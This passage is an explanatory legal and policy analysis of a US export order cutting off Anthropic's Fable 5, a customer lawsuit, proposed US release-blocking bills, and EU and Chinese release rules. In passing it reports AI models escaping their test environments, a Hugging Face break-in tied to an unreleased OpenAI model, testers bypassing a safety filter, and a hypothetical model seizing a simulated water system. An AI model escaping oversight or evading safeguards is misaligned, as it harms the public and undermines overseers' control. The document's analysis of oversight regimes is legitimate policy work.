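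| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | The bureau had long advised that remote use of software is not an export |

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. A control on only the weights would not have affected customers, but it could have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

The argument about answers starts from the definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build controlled hacking tools might qualify as technology, but the letter did not identify any controlled item. Most of the dangerous answers also did not yet exist when the department acted, and the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

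The government most needs the third reading because only that one supports a ban on all foreign use. Mayer Brown lists advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the bureau concluded that using software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill suggests that many members thought the bureau lacked that power, but the House's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

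The department's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone collects a very large number of a model's answers and trains another model on them. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If repeated questions can transfer much of a model's ability, access looks more like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes work back from object code to the human-readable source code, yet the regulations do not count its release to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison works well for that French engineer in Seattle but is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an ordinary export.

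The same essay raises an exemption for software that its maker has widely distributed. Fable 5 had an enormous number of users, but Anthropic distributed only its answers and kept the software on its own servers. The exemption would fit a model with published weights much better.

### Legion LegalTech's suit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that sells drafting and case-management software to lawyers, sued the United States in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and was still negotiating for its models' return. When Bloomberg asked about the suit, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration", according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. for Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*.

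In its complaint, Legion LegalTech claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* adds that the order had cut off access for Legion's software developers in Canada. The complaint described the damage as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

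Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict foreign transactions in a national emergency but protects the flow of "informational materials". Legion argued that this protection covers the models and their answers. Even if it does, it may not apply here, because the June letter was based on export law, which contains no such limit.

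Legion asked the court to vacate the order and to issue a preliminary injunction restoring its access while the case continued. Legion withdrew the suit in early July, after Fable 5 became available again, and no court ruled on the merits.

### Whether Legion could have won

Legion probably had standing. Its Canadian developers were among the people the order excluded, and the shutdown for American customers was a predictable result of an immediate ban that Anthropic had no reliable way to apply selectively. The government could have argued that its order restricted only Anthropic, and that Anthropic chose to cut off American customers as well. But in Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA (2025), the Supreme Court allowed fuel producers to challenge the approval of California rules that regulated only carmakers, because the rules would reduce fuel sales. A customer that loses a service when the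 government restricts its supplier is in a similar position. A court order in Legion's favour would also very likely have helped, since Anthropic had publicly promised to restore access as soon as it could.

Proving irreparable harm would have been more difficult. The appeals court in Washington held in Wisconsin Gas v. FERC (1985) that financial loss is normally not enough unless it threatens the existence of the business, which explains the word "existential" in the complaint. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor's. A judge would have wanted evidence of harm, such as cancelled contracts or a product that had stopped working. Legion could fairly have replied that it had no realistic chance of recovering its losses from the government later.

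The judge would also have weighed the public interest. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), the Supreme Court removed a lower court's limits on naval sonar training, largely out of deference to the Navy's judgement about military needs. The department could have asked for similar deference. Legion would have had unusually good evidence on the other side, because the cybersecurity experts who opposed the order were among the people the order was supposed to protect.

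Legion's largest obstacle was the Export Control Reform Act itself, which exempts functions under it from the APA's rules on public consultation and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Legion therefore could not expect to win by showing that the order was arbitrary, poorly explained or made without notice, which are the usual ways to defeat an agency. The exemption does not bar constitutional claims or a claim that the department acted ultra vires, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it.

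An ultra vires claim is much harder to win than an ordinary claim that an agency has misread a statute. FedEx brought one against the same department over rules that make carriers liable for helping with illegal exports, even if they do not know what is in a package. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim, explaining that a plaintiff must show that the agency plainly exceeded a limit set by Congress. In Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

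Under ordinary review, Legion would have had a good chance of persuading a judge that remote use is not an export. Since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But that decision interpreted the APA, which section 4821 largely removes from export cases. If the meaning of "export" is merely debatable, the government would probably defeat an ultra vires claim.

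Some of the strongest criticisms of the letter have a related problem. One criticism is that a worldwide ban does not match a rule about certain countries. That is a conflict with the department's own regulation, while an ultra vires claim is mainly about limits set by Congress. The better argument would have been that the department skipped a process required by section 4817, though a judge would have had to agree that the requirement was clear. Lawfare has a stronger argument of this kind against Trump's charge on exports of advanced chips, because the act contains an express prohibition.

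If Legion had continued its suit after 30 June, it would also have had to show that the case was not moot. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after officials had removed him from it, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back. Legion could have cited Kessler's testimony in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In an August letter, five senators were still asking which legal powers the administration would use in future and how a company could appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026). The government would have answered that the order concerned one fault in two models, and that Anthropic had since repaired the fault.

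A plaintiff that withdraws a suit this early can normally refile it, so Legion could return to court if the department imposed similar controls. It would need to move faster, because last time it took 11 days to sue and the controls ended a week later. A developer could sue sooner and would have much better evidence about the models, but Anthropic had more to gain from a settlement than from a ruling months later.

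## US bills that would let the government block a release

After the June export order, Anthropic called for a statute governing when officials may block a model. Anthropic and several members of Congress have since drafted proposals for one, none of which was law as of December 2026. The proposals differ mainly on whether a developer needs permission before releasing a model or may release it unless ordered to stop.

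### Bills that put a check before release

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that did badly in testing.

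Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so it would create a licensing regime. Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in October that voluntary safeguards cannot last because there is "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that waits for safety reasons may lose ground to one that does not. He also supported independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

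Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require a charter from Congress for AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and federal approval of high-risk systems before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework, not an introduced bill, and does not define "AI company".

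Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a milder bill, the American AI Security Act, in the House on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for abilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The bill goes well beyond Executive Order 14409, under which review is voluntary.

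### Bills that rely on an order to stop

The FRONTIER Act has no gate before release. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other House members. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers, and the money tests for the upper two cover the previous 36 months:

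- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government's emergency powers apply to every developer in this group.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. It also needs regular assessments by a private organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed.

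The licensed assessor judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. Read literally, this standard is lenient for a useful model. If a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the benefits outweigh the risk unless the chance of the catastrophe is at least 20%. The department's rules could make assessors more cautious, and would probably need to.

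The emergency power has a separate test that does not weigh benefits. The commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It can cover internal use and training as well as release, so it could apply to failures like the Hugging Face break-in. The secretary can also limit an order to certain users or purposes. Every order must describe the source of the danger and the conditions for lifting it, and a final order requires written findings. This is far more information than Anthropic received in the June export letter.

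Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision adds audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The revision would also leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the July text would have stopped states from adding certain duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that there was still no bill text in late November.

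Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, are preparing the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government block a model. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The evaluators could see a problem long before release, when the developer can still fix it easily. The sponsors promise due process, but in November they were still asking experts to comment on the text, so the grounds for blocking a model and the route of appeal may well change.

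Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, gives officials the least power. The Commerce Department could not stop a model on its own authority. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale. This is weak evidence that the threshold is too high, because the threshold is meant to stop a model before the harm occurs.

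The main terms compare as follows.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10²⁶ training operations | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Very large models from the biggest developers |
| Tester | Energy Department | NSA | Licensed private assessors, for the largest developers | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
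| Standard | Taking part in the tests | Carrying out the NSA's recommendations | No imminent catastrophic risk | No imminent risk above the harm thresholds |
| Time limit for review | None for each test | 30 days, plus up to 30 | None before release | None before release |
| If the government is late | No rule | Developer may release | Release does not depend on review | Release does not depend on review |
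| Who can block | Energy Department, if the developer will not take part | NSA, through its recommendations | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Appeal | Ordinary federal court review | Ordinary federal court review, unless the act replaces it | The act allows for setting aside, limiting or suspending an order | Normally the federal appeals court in Washington |
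| Start | Testing programme within 90 days of enactment | Once the Commerce Department has made rules | Rules within 180 days, safety plans and audits after a year | On enactment, unless the final text sets a later date |

### One disputed test under three proposals

Suppose a very large developer has trained a model called Heron 2 and plans to release it on 1 April. It gives the model to testers on 1 March. Heron 2 takes over a simulated water system in 6 of 40 attempts. The developer objects that the simulation had no working alarms and that a filter will block such requests from the public. The testers reply that they got past the filter twice.

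Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA's initial 30-day review would end on 31 March, but the agency extends it to 30 April. On 20 April it recommends a stronger filter. The developer still thinks the test was unrealistic, but to release Heron 2 it must generally either install the filter or persuade a court that the recommendation was unlawful. If the NSA had sent nothing by 30 April, the developer could have released the model the next day with the old filter.

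Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can release the model on 1 April despite the dispute. The developer has 14 days after an assessment report to answer the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor has another seven to judge the answer, but neither deadline delays the release. If the assessor thinks the danger is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model at once, or only bar its use on industrial control systems. The developer's objection to the test would matter a lot to that decision, because six successes against a system without alarms are weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

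Anthropic's draft also allows the release on 1 April, and the evaluator has the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But the Commerce Department must then go to court, and Heron 2 stays available until a judge orders otherwise. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, reads the draft as requiring the department to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. If he is right, the developer could probably defeat the request by offering to install the stronger filter. The public would then get the same product as under the NSA review, but only after several weeks with the weaker filter.

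### An agency's licence or a judge's order

Who has to sue depends on whether a bill lets an agency block a release or requires the government to get a court order. If an agency refuses a licence, the developer must sue, and its model normally stays off the market until it wins. The judge would usually review the evidence the agency had and ask whether its decision was reasonable, a standard that favours the agency when experts disagree about a test. If the government needs a court order, it must bring the case, the model stays available in the meantime, and the judge must rule for the developer if the evidence is evenly balanced.

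Calvin argues that Anthropic's draft favors the developer even more. The judge would not defer to the department's findings and would have to consider how a restriction harms the developer, but the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thinks the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also finds the emergency power weaker than in the FRONTIER Act, but he sees a reason to limit it, since a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse a power to shut down its models. Anthropic may have had the June export order in mind.

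American merger law shows how a system based on court orders can work. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, which officials can extend by asking for more information. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. To block it beforehand, they normally have to persuade a federal judge, who must predict how it would affect competition. Judges do this regularly, so they may be able to make forecasts about AI models too. But merging companies generally wait for the judge's decision, whereas a model that is already public may do damage before then. If the developer has published the weights, a government win in court would achieve almost nothing.

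The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course by letting the secretary act first and the developer challenge the order afterwards. This suits an emergency, but a mistaken order also takes effect immediately, and the developer may lose weeks of sales before anyone corrects it. Either design would face constitutional objections, which would probably be more serious for a ban that officials impose without first going to a judge.

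### Approval or refusal when the deadline passes

If the NSA misses the 30-day deadline, the American AI Security Act lets the developer release the model, so the developer does not need to sue over a late review. The rule also gives the NSA a strong reason to finish on time, or at least to issue some recommendation by then. A hurried recommendation to hold the model for more tests could keep it off the market longer than a careful review would have. The NSA might also say that the developer's submission is incomplete and that the 30 days have not begun, much as Frances Kelsey did with the thalidomide application. With an official less careful than Kelsey, the same power could leave the deadline with little practical effect.

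Automatic release also makes it harder for anyone else to sue. In Public Citizen v. FERC (2016), electricity charges took effect automatically because the federal energy commission had split 2–2 and did not stop them. The appeals court in Washington held that it could not review the result because the commission had taken no action. Congress later changed the law for such cases. A hospital that feared Heron 2 would have the same difficulty suing if the model became public only because the NSA had missed its deadline.

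Under a licensing regime such as the MONITOR Act, a developer can't release a model without approval, even if the review is late, unless the law makes an exception. The developer can ask a court to order a decision, but judges are reluctant to do so when an agency is short of staff. In In re Barr Laboratories (1991), the FDA had missed a 180-day statutory deadline for reviewing generic drugs. The same appeals court agreed that the agency had broken the law but refused to order a faster decision, because that would only have moved one company ahead of others in the queue. An AI developer might do better, because there are few frontier developers and a model loses its commercial value faster than a drug. It would still depend on a judge's discretion, whereas the American AI Security Act would let it release the model if the review was late.

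Whether automatic release or automatic refusal is the better default when a reviewer misses its deadline depends heavily on the reviewer's funding. A well-funded reviewer will rarely be late, so both rules should produce similar results. With a poorly funded one, automatic release would let dangerous models through unexamined, while automatic refusal would hold back harmless ones. A possible compromise is to delay release past the deadline only if the reviewer has already identified a specific danger. None of the four proposals in the table contains such a rule.

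### Who wants these laws, and the objections

The largest developers have asked for binding rules. OpenAI published a paper in June 2026 calling for mandatory testing. In September it urged congressional offices to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A law that applies to everyone would address Schiff's collective action problem by letting a company delay a model without losing customers to a less cautious rival. It could also protect established companies from competition if new ones cannot afford to comply.

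Anthropic's position has changed since October. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a new outline that would let the government block unsafe models and give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also suggested a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successors. That would delay internal use, which rules on public release do not cover. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

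The objection with the most political support is that reviews would delay releases. President Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against rushing legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It is hard to believe that a review of at most 60 days would bankrupt these companies, but 60 days is a long time at the pace of recent releases, and each substantial modification would trigger another NSA review. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this delay by not making developers wait for a review before release, but this means a dangerous model may reach the public before anyone stops it.

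Another worry is that large companies could capture the review process. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticised an early White House plan because it would have let companies help design their own review, and most people able to evaluate a frontier model already work for its developer. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring assessors to prove their independence and letting the government revoke their licences. Anthropic's draft only requires evaluators to register. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but a developer could still choose the evaluator likely to ask the fewest questions. Bullock considers licensing the minimum needed to stop evaluators from lowering their standards to win business.

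Supporters of private assessment think competition can benefit the public. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent AI verification, supports "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world results. The FRONTIER Act limits that accountability by protecting licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Losing a licence would be the main penalty, so accountability would depend largely on officials' willingness to revoke one.

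The third objection is that the government may lack the capacity to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that CAISI could control releases only to the extent that it kept up with new models. Since there are roughly five frontier laboratories, the paper suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from nothing. Gottheimer also prefers government testers, because outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances. The NSA is a reasonable choice to test hacking capabilities, though its expertise in biology is less obvious. Fees from developers could pay for more reviewers, as industry fees have at the FDA since 1992.

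The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to other parties. The break-in started inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

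In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block certain models and let their developers challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators disagreed in September about who should test the models.

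Any bill that does not pass by early January must start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both houses. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it would normally need (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 Democratic senators, an override would need at least 11 Republican senators, so a weaker bill or one attached to essential spending has a better chance than a licensing regime.

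### Florida's suit against OpenAI

In September 2026, without waiting for Congress, Florida sued OpenAI and asked the court to impose outside checks on how the company develops its models. Florida would have to prove that OpenAI broke an existing law, and then that outside checks are a suitable remedy. An order would bind only OpenAI, but it could cover development inside the company, where several of the federal bills would have little effect.

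Courts have supervised technology companies this way before. The 2002 judgment that settled the federal antitrust case against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code and an office on its campus. Microsoft had agreed to those terms, and a judge would probably be more hesitant to impose similar ones on a company that opposed them, especially if the state could show only a risk of future harm.

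A federal statute could also weaken Florida's case before it is decided. Calvin reads Anthropic's draft as barring states from enforcing court decrees that suspend the development or use of a model. An order to admit outside evaluators would not necessarily suspend either. But the draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that such an order conflicts with it. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave Florida in a stronger position, since it would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal rules do.

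## Release rules in the European Union and China

The European Union and China already have binding rules for releasing AI models, while Congress is still debating its bills. In the EU, a developer may release a model after judging the risks acceptable, and officials can intervene later. In China, officials must accept a developer's test results before it can release a chatbot to the public.

### What the EU requires before and after release

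The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. According to the law firm Steptoe, the act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The rules apply wherever the developer is based.

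A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. It must also reduce the model's risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed.

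The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out these steps:

| Time | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| At least two weeks before release | Adopt a safety framework with measurable levels of risk |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable with a margin for error |
| By release | Give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a Model Report that justifies the decision |
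| After release | Monitor the model, give outside evaluators free access, and normally update the report on its most capable models every six months |
| After a serious incident | Report within two days if the model disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death |

The developer decides how much risk is acceptable but must justify its criteria. The Model Report must include the test results, random samples of the model's outputs, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits a shorter interim report first. So the public may use a model for three weeks before officials see the complete evidence.

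No step in this process requires an official's prior approval, so the act imposes a duty that officials enforce later rather than a licensing regime. The code mentions staged access, such as starting with vetted users, only as one example of a safeguard.

Two articles in The Next Web appear to disagree about whether Europe has a check before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, writes that it has none, while Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Under the act, a developer does not have to wait for an evaluation, which supports Constantin on the main point. The Commission's power to demand an evaluation before launch is also open to dispute, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research,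 development or prototyping before they reach the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*).

The act allows a form of staged trial, mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A developer can test one on consenting people for up to six months if a national authority approves the plan. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the trial may generally begin, much as a drug trial may in the United States. Developers can also test systems under official supervision in a regulatory sandbox. Frontier models do not have to go through either process before release.

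### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

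*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before making the request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Anthropic got out of the June export order through similar negotiations, but no law set out a procedure for them.

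So far the Commission has sent AI providers formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said officials could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

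On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press. She said investigations were possible.

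It is unclear whether the act covers those incidents, since it generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts think the act does not apply, while a Commission official thinks it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. Under the official's reading, the act would cover some internal failures, but only after they had caused problems outside the company.

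Staffing is another limit. The AI Office has 145 employees, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to Soares. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 in that team. They had assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

### Whether the rules have delayed models

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. In the most striking case, Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model in the world, although developers could use it through the programming interface from the first day.

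The report tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mainly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. This is weak evidence about the act's future effect, because the data end before the Commission could enforce these duties. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to the EU. The American export order of June then cut Europeans off from Claude Fable 5.

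Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) lists more recent examples of products unavailable in most of the EU: Apple's revamped Siri, Meta's Muse, and OpenAI's assistant, dots. Several EU laws apply to these consumer products, so their absence does not show that the AI Act has delayed a model. European customers of GPT-6 Astra had a different problem in September, when OpenAI offered no EU data zone for the model, according to Constantin's *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (2026).

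### Challenging a restriction in the EU courts

No EU court has ruled on an order to restrict or recall a general-purpose AI model. Before acting, the Commission would have to give the developer its reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, at least ten working days to respond. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* traces these and other procedural rights to an EU regulation on product safety checks.

The developer would then normally have two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure. The Commission might object that only measures with binding legal effects can be annulled, and that Article 93 only allows it to make a "request". The developer would have a good answer, since the AI Act allows fines for ignoring such a request.

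Suing does not suspend the measure. To get interim relief, the developer must show a plausible case and serious, irreparable harm, and its interests must outweigh the public's. Lost sales are rarely enough, because money can usually make up for them later. A developer could argue that a frontier model loses most of its value within months and that nobody could reliably calculate the loss. That argument is reasonable, but a judge would weigh it against a danger that may also be irreparable.

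In the main case, the developer would probably argue that the restriction is disproportionate. A measure must be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than necessary, and not excessive in its effects. A complete recall is hard to justify if a stronger filter would deal with a hacking risk. The EU Charter's freedom to conduct a business adds little to the developer's argument, because public authorities have wide power to restrict it. In Sky Österreich (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a rule that required a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let competitors use short extracts for little or no payment.

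The nearest precedent on uncertain risks is Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002). Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, making related antibiotics ineffective in hospitals. Denmark banned the additive in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee reviewed the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, nevertheless withdrew the additive's authorisation across the EU that December.

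Pfizer lost. The court applied the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before there is full scientific proof of it, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. They need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and if they depart from their expert committee's conclusion, they must give reasons of at least equal scientific quality. The court found that the Council had given such reasons, using parts of the committee's own analysis, reports from other expert bodies and a Danish experiment in which resistance spread between bacteria in rats.

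The judges asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error, and found that it had not. They did not decide which scientists were right. They also considered the ban proportionate, because farmers could raise animals without the additive, though perhaps at higher cost, and because public health took priority over Pfizer's losses.

The case would help the Commission considerably in a dispute over an AI model. Real break-ins and repeated test results would probably make a risk more than hypothetical, even if experts disagreed about its size. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also invokes the precautionary principle. But a general fear that a capable model might do something terrible would not be enough. If the AI Office's testers had found the model safe, the Commission would need its own careful analysis.

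A developer would find more support in Artegodan v Commission (2002). The same court annulled Commission decisions withdrawing several slimming drugs, mainly because the Commission lacked the power to make them. The court added that an authority that withdraws an approved drug must prove its case, and that a change in expert opinion without new data is not enough.

Even a good legal challenge may be decided only after the model in question has been replaced. Judges refused in 1999 to suspend the virginiamycin ban, and the final judgment came almost four years after the Council adopted the ban. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra had a successor within three months.

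### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials treat most public chatbots as such services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system through its provincial offices. The measures do not cover research, internal use or services for foreign customers.

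The company tests its service, or pays a laboratory to do so, and submits the results with its test questions and blocked keywords. Officials then try the service themselves. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, gives the pass marks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
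| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all the listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The limit on refusing harmless questions prevents a company from passing by making its service refuse almost everything. The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the state, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy. These mostly concern the content a service generates, and the list has no separate entry for hacking ability or help with biological weapons. A Chinese service could therefore pass without the kind of evaluation that OpenAI ran on Astra.

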